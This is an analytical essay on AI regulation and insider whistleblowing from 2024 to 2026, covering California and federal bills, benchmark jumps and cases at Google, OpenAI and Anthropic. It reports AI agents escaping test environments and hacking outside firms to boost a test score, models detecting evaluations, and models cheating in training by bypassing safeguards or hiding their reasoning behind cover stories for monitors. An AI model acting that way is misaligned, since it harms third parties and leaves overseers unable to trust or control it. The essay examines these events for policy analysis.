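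A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also picks out models by the amount of computation used in training. If the objection to size thresholds had been decisive, it would have counted against SB 53 too. But SB 53 requires much less, so a badly chosen threshold does less damage. The veto delayed a California law by about a year and made it considerably weaker. Whether the veto was a mistake depends on what the audits would have found, which nobody knows.

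Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed more fundamentally. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compared AI to electricity and the internet, and predicted its economic and social effects would take decades. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into useful products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. This last step is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. They expected familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access to keep AI under control. They opposed policies that restrict who may have powerful models, because such policies concentrate power, and preferred to make society more resilient to many kinds of failure.

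Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast covers decades, so eighteen months is too short to prove it wrong. High test scores do not refute it either, because they distinguish what AI can do in a test from what it changes in the world. Their argument is weaker for harms that do not depend on adoption. A hospital can wait five years before it trusts an AI system, but waiting will not stop somebody else's AI system from breaking into its network.

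The Trump administration's main objections were economic and strategic. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry as it was taking off. House Republicans then passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. According to Bullock, the White House spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, and its statements changed remarkably after the Mythos announcement. It still opposed a slowdown. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, saying China would not join one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In early November Trump told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust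 regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

Vance's prediction has been tested only weakly. Companies kept releasing stronger models after European and Californian rules took effect, but those rules mostly require assessments and disclosure, so this is little evidence of what licensing or a pause would do to the industry.

### Escapes from test environments, and the calls to slow down

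By the summer of 2026 some companies were asking for more than regulation. On 4 June Anthropic published a post by Marina Favaro, its head of internal research, and Jack Clark, its head of policy. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that they warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, and proposed a worldwide agreement to pause or slow the development of frontier models. Anthropic's own wording was milder than some headlines. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) quotes the company as wanting the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause".

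On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got out of a closed test environment. The agents reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic also admitted to breaches during cybersecurity testing, in which its agents reportedly entered the networks of three companies. Monitoring systems were off during earlier OpenAI tests, according to a Reuters report cited in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August, House Democrats put 51 signatures on two letters asking the companies to explain themselves.

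The incidents confirmed part of the earlier warnings. In 2023, Altman had proposed testing whether models could escape, and Anderljung and colleagues had listed evading human control among the dangerous abilities that future models might have. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) collects reactions to 19 incidents listed by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. Stephen Casper, a critic of "evidence-based" AI policy, pointed out that none of the incidents involved "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with any request. His co-author Dylan Hadfield-Menell added that the evaluators had switched off some external guardrails, so the tests lacked some of the protections around a released product.

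The agents also did much less than the worst predictions describe. They were trying to get a better test score, and did not copy their own weights or look for other computers to run on. Staff could still have cut the power. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, although they broke other rules.

California's SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the breach. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developer to evade its controls. The public learned of this clear early warning largely because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

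A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026). In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) went further, calling on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately, with outside verification, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

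In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September, Pachocki (2026) predicted that the next few years would bring capability jumps at least as large as the recent ones, and that AI would increasingly drive its own development. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had relied heavily on reading its models' written-out reasoning for signs of bad intentions. That method was becoming less dependable because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing anything down. Pachocki wanted auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety standards that companies would have to meet before continuing development.

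The same essay says that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself, because Pachocki sees no other way to stay at the frontier. It also argues for continuing because people will need powerful AI to defend computer systems against other AI. Whether readers take this as a confession or an excuse, it fits the racing model, in which companies that would all prefer caution still choose speed. Two days later OpenAI announced a mathematical proof by an unreleased model stronger than the one it had just put on sale.

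Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was more pessimistic about prevention. In *On the Loose*, a personal essay published in Hyperdimensional at about the same time, Ball considered it inevitable that AI agents would "sooner or later" pay for their own computing power and run in many places at once, where no human could switch them off. Ball thought a complete ban would push such agents into crime, and instead proposed permanent identifiers that would let others trace an agent to a responsible person, or freeze the assets of an ownerless agent that broke the law. People would keep the right to speak anonymously. Nobody had built such a system, and Ball doubted that the US government could do it alone.

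Ball was not a lifelong campaigner for AI rules. He had opposed SB 1047 and advised the Trump White House, and later supported SB 53. He ends the essay by apologizing for not having spoken more seriously about the danger before. Ball writes that in 2024 and 2025, people in AI policy kept their frankest discussions private because anyone who acknowledged a serious risk was called a "doomer". If that is right, public statements from those years understate how worried some insiders were. Companies also gain from making their products sound powerful, which could bias the record the other way. That incentive was weaker for Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned that week over the race between the two companies.

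### Did abilities jump?

The case for acting early is stronger if AI abilities rise suddenly, and some test scores did. FrontierMath is a set of difficult math problems from the research group Epoch AI, with the hardest in Tier 4. Humanity's Last Exam covers expert questions from many subjects. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can improve another model, so it is relevant to fears of AI self-improvement.

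| Test | Earlier best scores | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | 9.9% (September 2025), 23.2% (March 2026) | 41.8% (August 2026) |

The later FrontierMath score, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved on a revised set of problems, is from QbitAI (2026), *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The starting score for Humanity's Last Exam is from the paper that introduced it, by Phan and colleagues (2025). The later score is from Anthropic (2026), *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and is not exactly comparable because Anthropic's model could use tools. The PostTrainBench scores are from *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by Clark (2026), Anthropic's head of policy.

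The three PostTrainBench scores can fairly be described as an acceleration or as a steady trend, depending on the measure. Progress sped up in percentage points, from about 2.2 a month before March 2026 to about 3.7 afterwards, but its growth rate slowed slightly, from about 15% a month to about 12%.

A test's design can also cause a sudden jump in scores. Suppose a model's ability rises by one level a month and it solves every problem below its level. If a test has 50 problems spread evenly over 50 levels, the score rises by 2 percentage points a month. If 40 of the 50 problems lie between levels 20 and 24, the score rises by 80 percentage points in about five months, although the model improves at the same rate. Tests of very hard problems are probably closer to the second design, because their makers leave out problems that current models can solve.

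Longer-run measures look smoother. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed how long skilled people took over various tasks, mostly in software, and found the length of task that the best models could complete half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and found in late 2025 that the best models had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. So the record contains at least one real acceleration, around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. It took many months of data to detect.

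In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November mathematicians had AI-assisted proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and of VP ≠ VNP. The latter is a central problem about the limits of computation, which Aaronson (2026) discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A year earlier no AI system had solved a problem of this importance.

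Abilities jumped by this measure, but it cannot show partial progress because a theorem is either proved or not. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is about a hundred years of continuous work for a single agent. Jumps therefore also depend on spending. A company with enough computers can produce one whenever it decides to pay for it, and a regulator who has tested only a single copy of the model may not anticipate it.

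Even a steady trend could leave lawmakers little time. Suppose that an AI system becomes dangerous once it can do a week's expert work (40 hours), and that the best current system can manage four hours. At METR's seven-month doubling time, AI would reach that point in about 23 months. California took the same time to get from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 to SB 53 coming into force. With a four-month doubling time, AI would get there in 13 months.

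The evidence therefore supports the premise that AI abilities can advance faster than legislation, but it does not show that they leap unpredictably. Opponents can reasonably reply that, if broad trends are fairly steady, a legislature can write a rule in advance that takes effect only when models pass a stated test, provided that somebody chooses the right test.

### What companies said and what they lobbied for

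In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff was pleased that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, was more suspicious. In September 2026 he said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Bores is not a neutral witness, since a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had campaigned against his run for Congress.

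OpenAI's record shows a reversal. In 2023 Altman called for AI licensing. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047 and argued that such rules should come from the federal government, which was at least consistent with wanting a national agency. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. That May Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wider political shift away from strict rules in these years.

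Some of this may have an innocent explanation. A company may want one good national law and think that fifty state laws would be worse. But if it opposes the state laws while Congress passes nothing, the result is no law, whatever it intended. In September 2026, OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying it was working on safeguards that no government yet required, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue," Ball told Axios.

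Anthropic's public statements and lobbying were closer together. It endorsed SB 53, and Amodei called a ten-year ban on state AI rules "too blunt", as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. One important exception is that Anthropic has repeatedly tried to limit the government's power to stop a company before harm occurs. In July 2024 it asked California to remove most enforcement before harm from SB 1047. After the legislature made changes, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

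In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Organisations that evaluate models would need no licence, and the law would override some state rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

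Court review serves a reasonable purpose, because a government that can block models could misuse that power against companies it dislikes. But requiring the government to show that catastrophe is imminent fits badly with the warnings Anthropic had issued in June. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, the government may have to act while the danger is still uncertain, and it would struggle to meet that test in court. Anthropic might answer that an international slowdown needs a separate agreement, which a domestic bill could not provide.

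Other companies work through trade associations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes one group's campaign for a single national standard, after technology companies lost fights over the issue in the Senate and in Connecticut.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

The first version of the FRONTIER Act appeared in June 2026 as part of a draft called the Great American AI Act, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall as written because it overrode so many state laws. Seven weeks later, and two days after OpenAI disclosed its breach, the two representatives and four co-sponsors introduced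 the draft's frontier provisions as a separate bill. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* praised the speed. A press release from Trahan's office cited the escape as something that should not stay behind closed doors.

The July bill set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a month-long violation could have drawn a federal penalty thirty times as large. The July bill also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

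Other proposals responded more directly to the summer's events. A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as an answer to *Pacing the Frontier*. The Act would have CAISI, the government's testing centre, track how well AI systems develop other AI systems. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but Roll Call found no consensus in Congress in September (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

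By 4 December three broad proposals were under consideration. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main requirement | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Revised by Trahan, without a Republican partner |
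| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | Announced by Schiff on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. A company in Hugging Face's position could then seek compensation without showing that anyone meant to attack it. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act's Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, stressed that companies should do their homework before wide release and that states could still set their own safeguards.

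The choice of tester may matter as much as the standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an earlier federal blueprint, argues that mandatory testing is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors because there are only about five frontier labs. Private assessors might find it easier to hire scarce experts, but they would need protection from the companies whose models they judge.

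None of these proposals is likely to bind anyone soon. Bills that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Even if the new Congress enacted the SAFE AI Act in January, most of its requirements would not apply until July 2028, though its emergency powers would begin almost at once.

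## Case reports from inside AI companies

Until Congress passes one of those bills, outsiders will learn some of what happens inside AI companies only from the people who work there. Since 2020, several of these people have become widely known for resigning in protest or for disputing why they lost their jobs. Some revealed much more than others.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. With several colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender, she wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of ever larger language models. They worried about the energy used in training, the prejudices that models pick up from internet text, and how easily readers mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She replied with conditions, including that Google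 tell her who had objected and why, and wrote that she would arrange a leaving date if it refused. Google refused and ended her employment at once.

Gebru says that Google fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation and brought the date forward because she had criticised the company in an email to colleagues. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that it had reached internal reviewers a day before the deadline when they needed two weeks. Members of her team replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. The two sides largely agree on the sequence of events. An offer to leave later, on certain conditions, is not quite a resignation, so Google's description favours the company. But Gebru had given Google an ultimatum, which it was entitled to reject.

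The paper contained no secrets and drew on published research, so readers could check its claims without relying on Gebru's position at Google. She did reveal something new about how the company treated research that criticised its own products, which she knew at first hand. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the doubts the episode had raised among staff, and the company later promised to change how it reviewed research and handled departures. In February 2021 it also dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching them for evidence about Gebru's treatment.

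### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting. He announced his resignation in April 2024 on the web forum LessWrong. He had come to think that safety was losing out to the race for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people at most tasks). In a comment on the same forum on 11 May, he made a more important disclosure, that he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, cites press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

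Six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms. Besides the lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI, they forbade anyone who signed to mention that the agreement existed. OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017, and by one estimate more than 500 people may have signed. Outsiders heard nothing for so long because everyone who signed had promised not to mention the agreement.

Soon after the terms became public, Sam Altman apologised, wrote that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard agreements and released most former employees from it. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, but he could not have known he would when he refused to sign, so his refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere.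 Anthropic also had non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, which it began removing that June.

This is the most successful disclosure of these cases. Journalists could check it against documents, and OpenAI corrected the practice within weeks. But the documents were about employment contracts. They showed that the company had discouraged former staff from criticising it, but contained nothing about how dangerous its models were.

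### Jan Leike's resignation

On the day Vox published the terms, Jan Leike explained on X why he had resigned from OpenAI. He and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had led the company's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

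As head of the team, Leike knew first-hand what it had requested and received. His complaint is stronger evidence than a team leader's usual wish for more resources, because in 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to that. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had much more to do and was committed to doing it. The company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. By the end of the month Leike had joined Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for some caution about his later criticism of OpenAI.

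Sutskever left in the same week and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. The two people who knew the team best had publicly drawn opposite conclusions. But OpenAI's exit terms at the time penalised criticism and allowed praise, so outsiders could learn less from a friendly farewell than they normally would.

In August Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he suspected many of the other safety researchers who had left shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it, though he said he could not speak for all of them. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks, and said the company's lobbyists and communications staff had a growing say in what was suitable to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

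### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter, which Kokotajlo had helped to organise. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories warned of dangers ranging from greater inequality to human extinction, and asked AI companies to adopt four principles: to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

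The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves when the other channels had failed, and much commercially valuable information could count as relevant to risk. But without such a promise, a company that ignores an internal report can also stop anyone else from hearing about it.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group called OpenAI reckless without giving many details. The signers could answer that confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more, as Kokotajlo's original contract still did. That is a fair reply, but readers can't tell an insider who knows of something alarming and isn't allowed to reveal it from one who has only a general worry.

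OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to an anonymous hotline, open since April, and to a new Safety and Security Committee. VentureBeat reported that many of the committee's members were existing OpenAI directors. In October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. OpenAI whistleblowers also sent a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission that summer, with no publicly known result. AIWI credits the affair with influencing a federal whistleblower bill and the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, although SB 1047 already included some such protections.

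### The OpenAI executive dismissed in January 2026

Ryan Beiermeister was the OpenAI vice president in charge of the rules for using its products. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations with adults. She doubted that the company could keep minors out of it, or that its defences against child-exploitation material were good enough. OpenAI had dismissed her in early January, telling her she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. Beiermeister called the allegation absolutely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

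Outsiders have little beyond these statements to go on. The timing of the dismissal, after her objections, is weak evidence of why it happened. OpenAI employed her partly to raise objections, and almost any dismissal of a safety executive will follow a disagreement about safety, whatever the real reason. OpenAI postponed the feature in March, which suggests it was not ready. That gives some support to her view of the product but doesn't show why she lost her job.

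### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

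Reports of Coxon's career conflict. Fortune's headline for *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) gives him three years at Anthropic, but the article explains that the three years covered both Anthropic and OpenAI. The best source is Coxon's own interview with Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He spent four months at Anthropic and left two months before his shares would have vested, which fits the company's six-month waiting period. That leaves more than two and a half years at OpenAI. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls him a safety researcher, but in his resignation post Coxon described his work as pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

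Coxon therefore knew firsthand how models were developing and what colleagues said about them. He told ABC that people throughout the company discussed the big risks perhaps a couple of times a week, and more often in recent months. He told Mills that models detecting when someone was testing them was now "just a daily fact" of the work. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, though he expected that pressure to race would eventually force companies to cut corners. These remarks were much milder than his posts, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

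Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Another employee, Samuel Marks, thought that extinction could happen in the next few years. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan. That is more informative than the prediction of extinction, because the head of alignment science should know whether a plan exists. These statements also make it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled newcomer, though his colleagues are not independent witnesses, since they work with the same models and discuss them every week.

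Anthropic did not immediately respond to Huamani's request for comment. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a call to slow AI development. Altman and Elon Musk also said development had to slow. Coxon was delighted, but the posts were probably only part of the reason for these calls. The summer's escapes from test environments had already alarmed the industry, and OpenAI's chief scientist had asked for enforceable safety standards two days before Coxon resigned.

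### The response in Congress and New York

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes a rush of ideas, including a special session, a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. House Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The House had only four session days left before the November election, and many Democrats were already talking about 2027.

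Not everyone accepted the warning. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and stressed that AI had to flourish. The senior Democrat on one House committee, who asked not to be named, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that, in their experience, people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

That is a sensible way to treat strangers with alarming forecasts, since most such forecasts are probably wrong. But it works badly when the forecaster has unusually good evidence, because it means ignoring the evidence. The same lawmaker agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported the select committee, partly because it would save the lawmaker's staff from having to study the subject.

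The New York City Council moved faster, though it has much less power over the companies. Its speaker, Julie Menin, invited Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, to a hearing on 5 October. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also sent representatives. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that all but Meta agreed to come only after Menin's office warned them of possible subpoenas.

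Coxon told the council that, on the current path, it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in extinction. He also said AI could bring tremendous benefits. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that the former employees described a reckless culture at the companies, while the companies' representatives emphasised their safety work and the ways AI already improves daily life.

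The title of McDonough (2026), *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing*, suggests that the companies did not make a good impression. Their representatives could not put a number on the worst-case risk, according to *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026). This counts against them less than it seems to, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate that number. Coxon's "more likely than not" is also a personal judgement. It would have been more useful to ask what the companies had measured, and what result would make them stop.

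Menin gave whistleblowers too much credit in saying before the hearing that they "are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI" (Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Scientists and executives had warned of the dangers in public for years, and whistleblowers did not expose the main incidents of that summer. Hugging Face announced the break-in to its systems before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, and independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. One of the council's bills would give whistleblowers a share of any fines that follow from their reports, but it would do little for someone like Coxon, who reported no violation.

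### Whether the warnings are marketing

Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about human extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so the suspicion was reasonable.

The charge that fears about AI are a "marketing stunt" fits executives better than it fits Coxon, who denied it. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned OpenAI equity, which might benefit if frightening talk made investors keener on AI, but he was asking for a slowdown, which would presumably make those shares less valuable. Saying that one's employer is acting irresponsibly is also an odd way to advertise it.

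Dean Ball's account of AI policy in 2024 and 2025 describes insiders as more alarmed in private than in public. The marketing theory also implies the reverse. Anthropic warned of "existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its share sale. But companies usually list dangers in such filings to protect themselves if investors later sue, so the warning is weak evidence of either marketing or sincere fear.

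A better reason for doubt is that people who work together can talk each other into exaggerated beliefs. Coxon himself complained of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. If colleagues can exaggerate the threat from competitors, they can also exaggerate the threat from their own models without anyone lying.

### OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

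On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were researchers who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

A week later, the three published a letter and gave separate accounts on social media, which Forlini (2026) describes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was examining the break-in from outside. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally, that it had fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting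 and which its IT staff had not removed when she asked.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), adds that Wang said she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep their models' written reasoning understandable to people. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

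OpenAI denied that it was punishing critics. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not publish the details. Employers often keep personnel matters private for good reasons, but as a result, almost everything outsiders know about OpenAI's specific reasons comes from the people it dismissed.

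Twenty House Democrats later wrote, in a letter of 29 October, that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). People use disappearing messages both to hide misconduct and for ordinary privacy. In a dispute like this one they hurt both sides, because the deleted messages could have proved the company's case or cleared the researchers. All three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

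Koch and his co-authors see OpenAI as hypocritical for dismissing people who talked to outside evaluators just after it signed the White House accord, which promised outside audits. But a company can give auditors access through an agreed channel and still forbid its staff to pass them information privately. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect such details, because they could help somebody break into its systems.

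On the other hand, OpenAI had given METR and Redwood six days of access after the break-in, which critics thought was too little. Its own staff may have found it hard to tell which conversations were permitted. The best evidence would be a comparison with how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules for reasons unrelated to safety. If they kept their jobs, the researchers' suspicion would look much stronger. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Nolan quotes, declined to take a firm view without knowing what the three had shared and with whom.

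The dismissals may discourage others from speaking up even if OpenAI was right. The three wrote that current employees had become afraid to do so. They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to restrict METR's access or end its work with the company. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to maintain OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until there is independent oversight. They gave the company until 13 November to answer.

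The same House letter describes a much less famous warning, which two OpenAI employees gave executives months before the Hugging Face break-in. They said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. The lawmakers took this account from The New York Times and complained that OpenAI had left it out of its August reply to an earlier letter.

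If the report is accurate, this was a missed warning. The two employees described a specific weakness to people who could fix it, and an accident of the kind they feared then happened. Some evidence suggests that listening would have helped. OpenAI said on 29 October that when it replayed the incident with its new monitors, they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Monitors built before the accident might have done worse, because engineers would not have known exactly what to catch, but 30 hours is a large margin.

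### Employees' fears about unreleased models

In late November, more than two dozen people described the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). They said both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

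The sources gave two technical reasons. The first was that more capable models get better during reinforcement learning at earning high scores by cheating, which can include bypassing safeguards. The second was that the most advanced internal models had reportedly begun to hide their reasoning or to write a "cover story" for the people monitoring it. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

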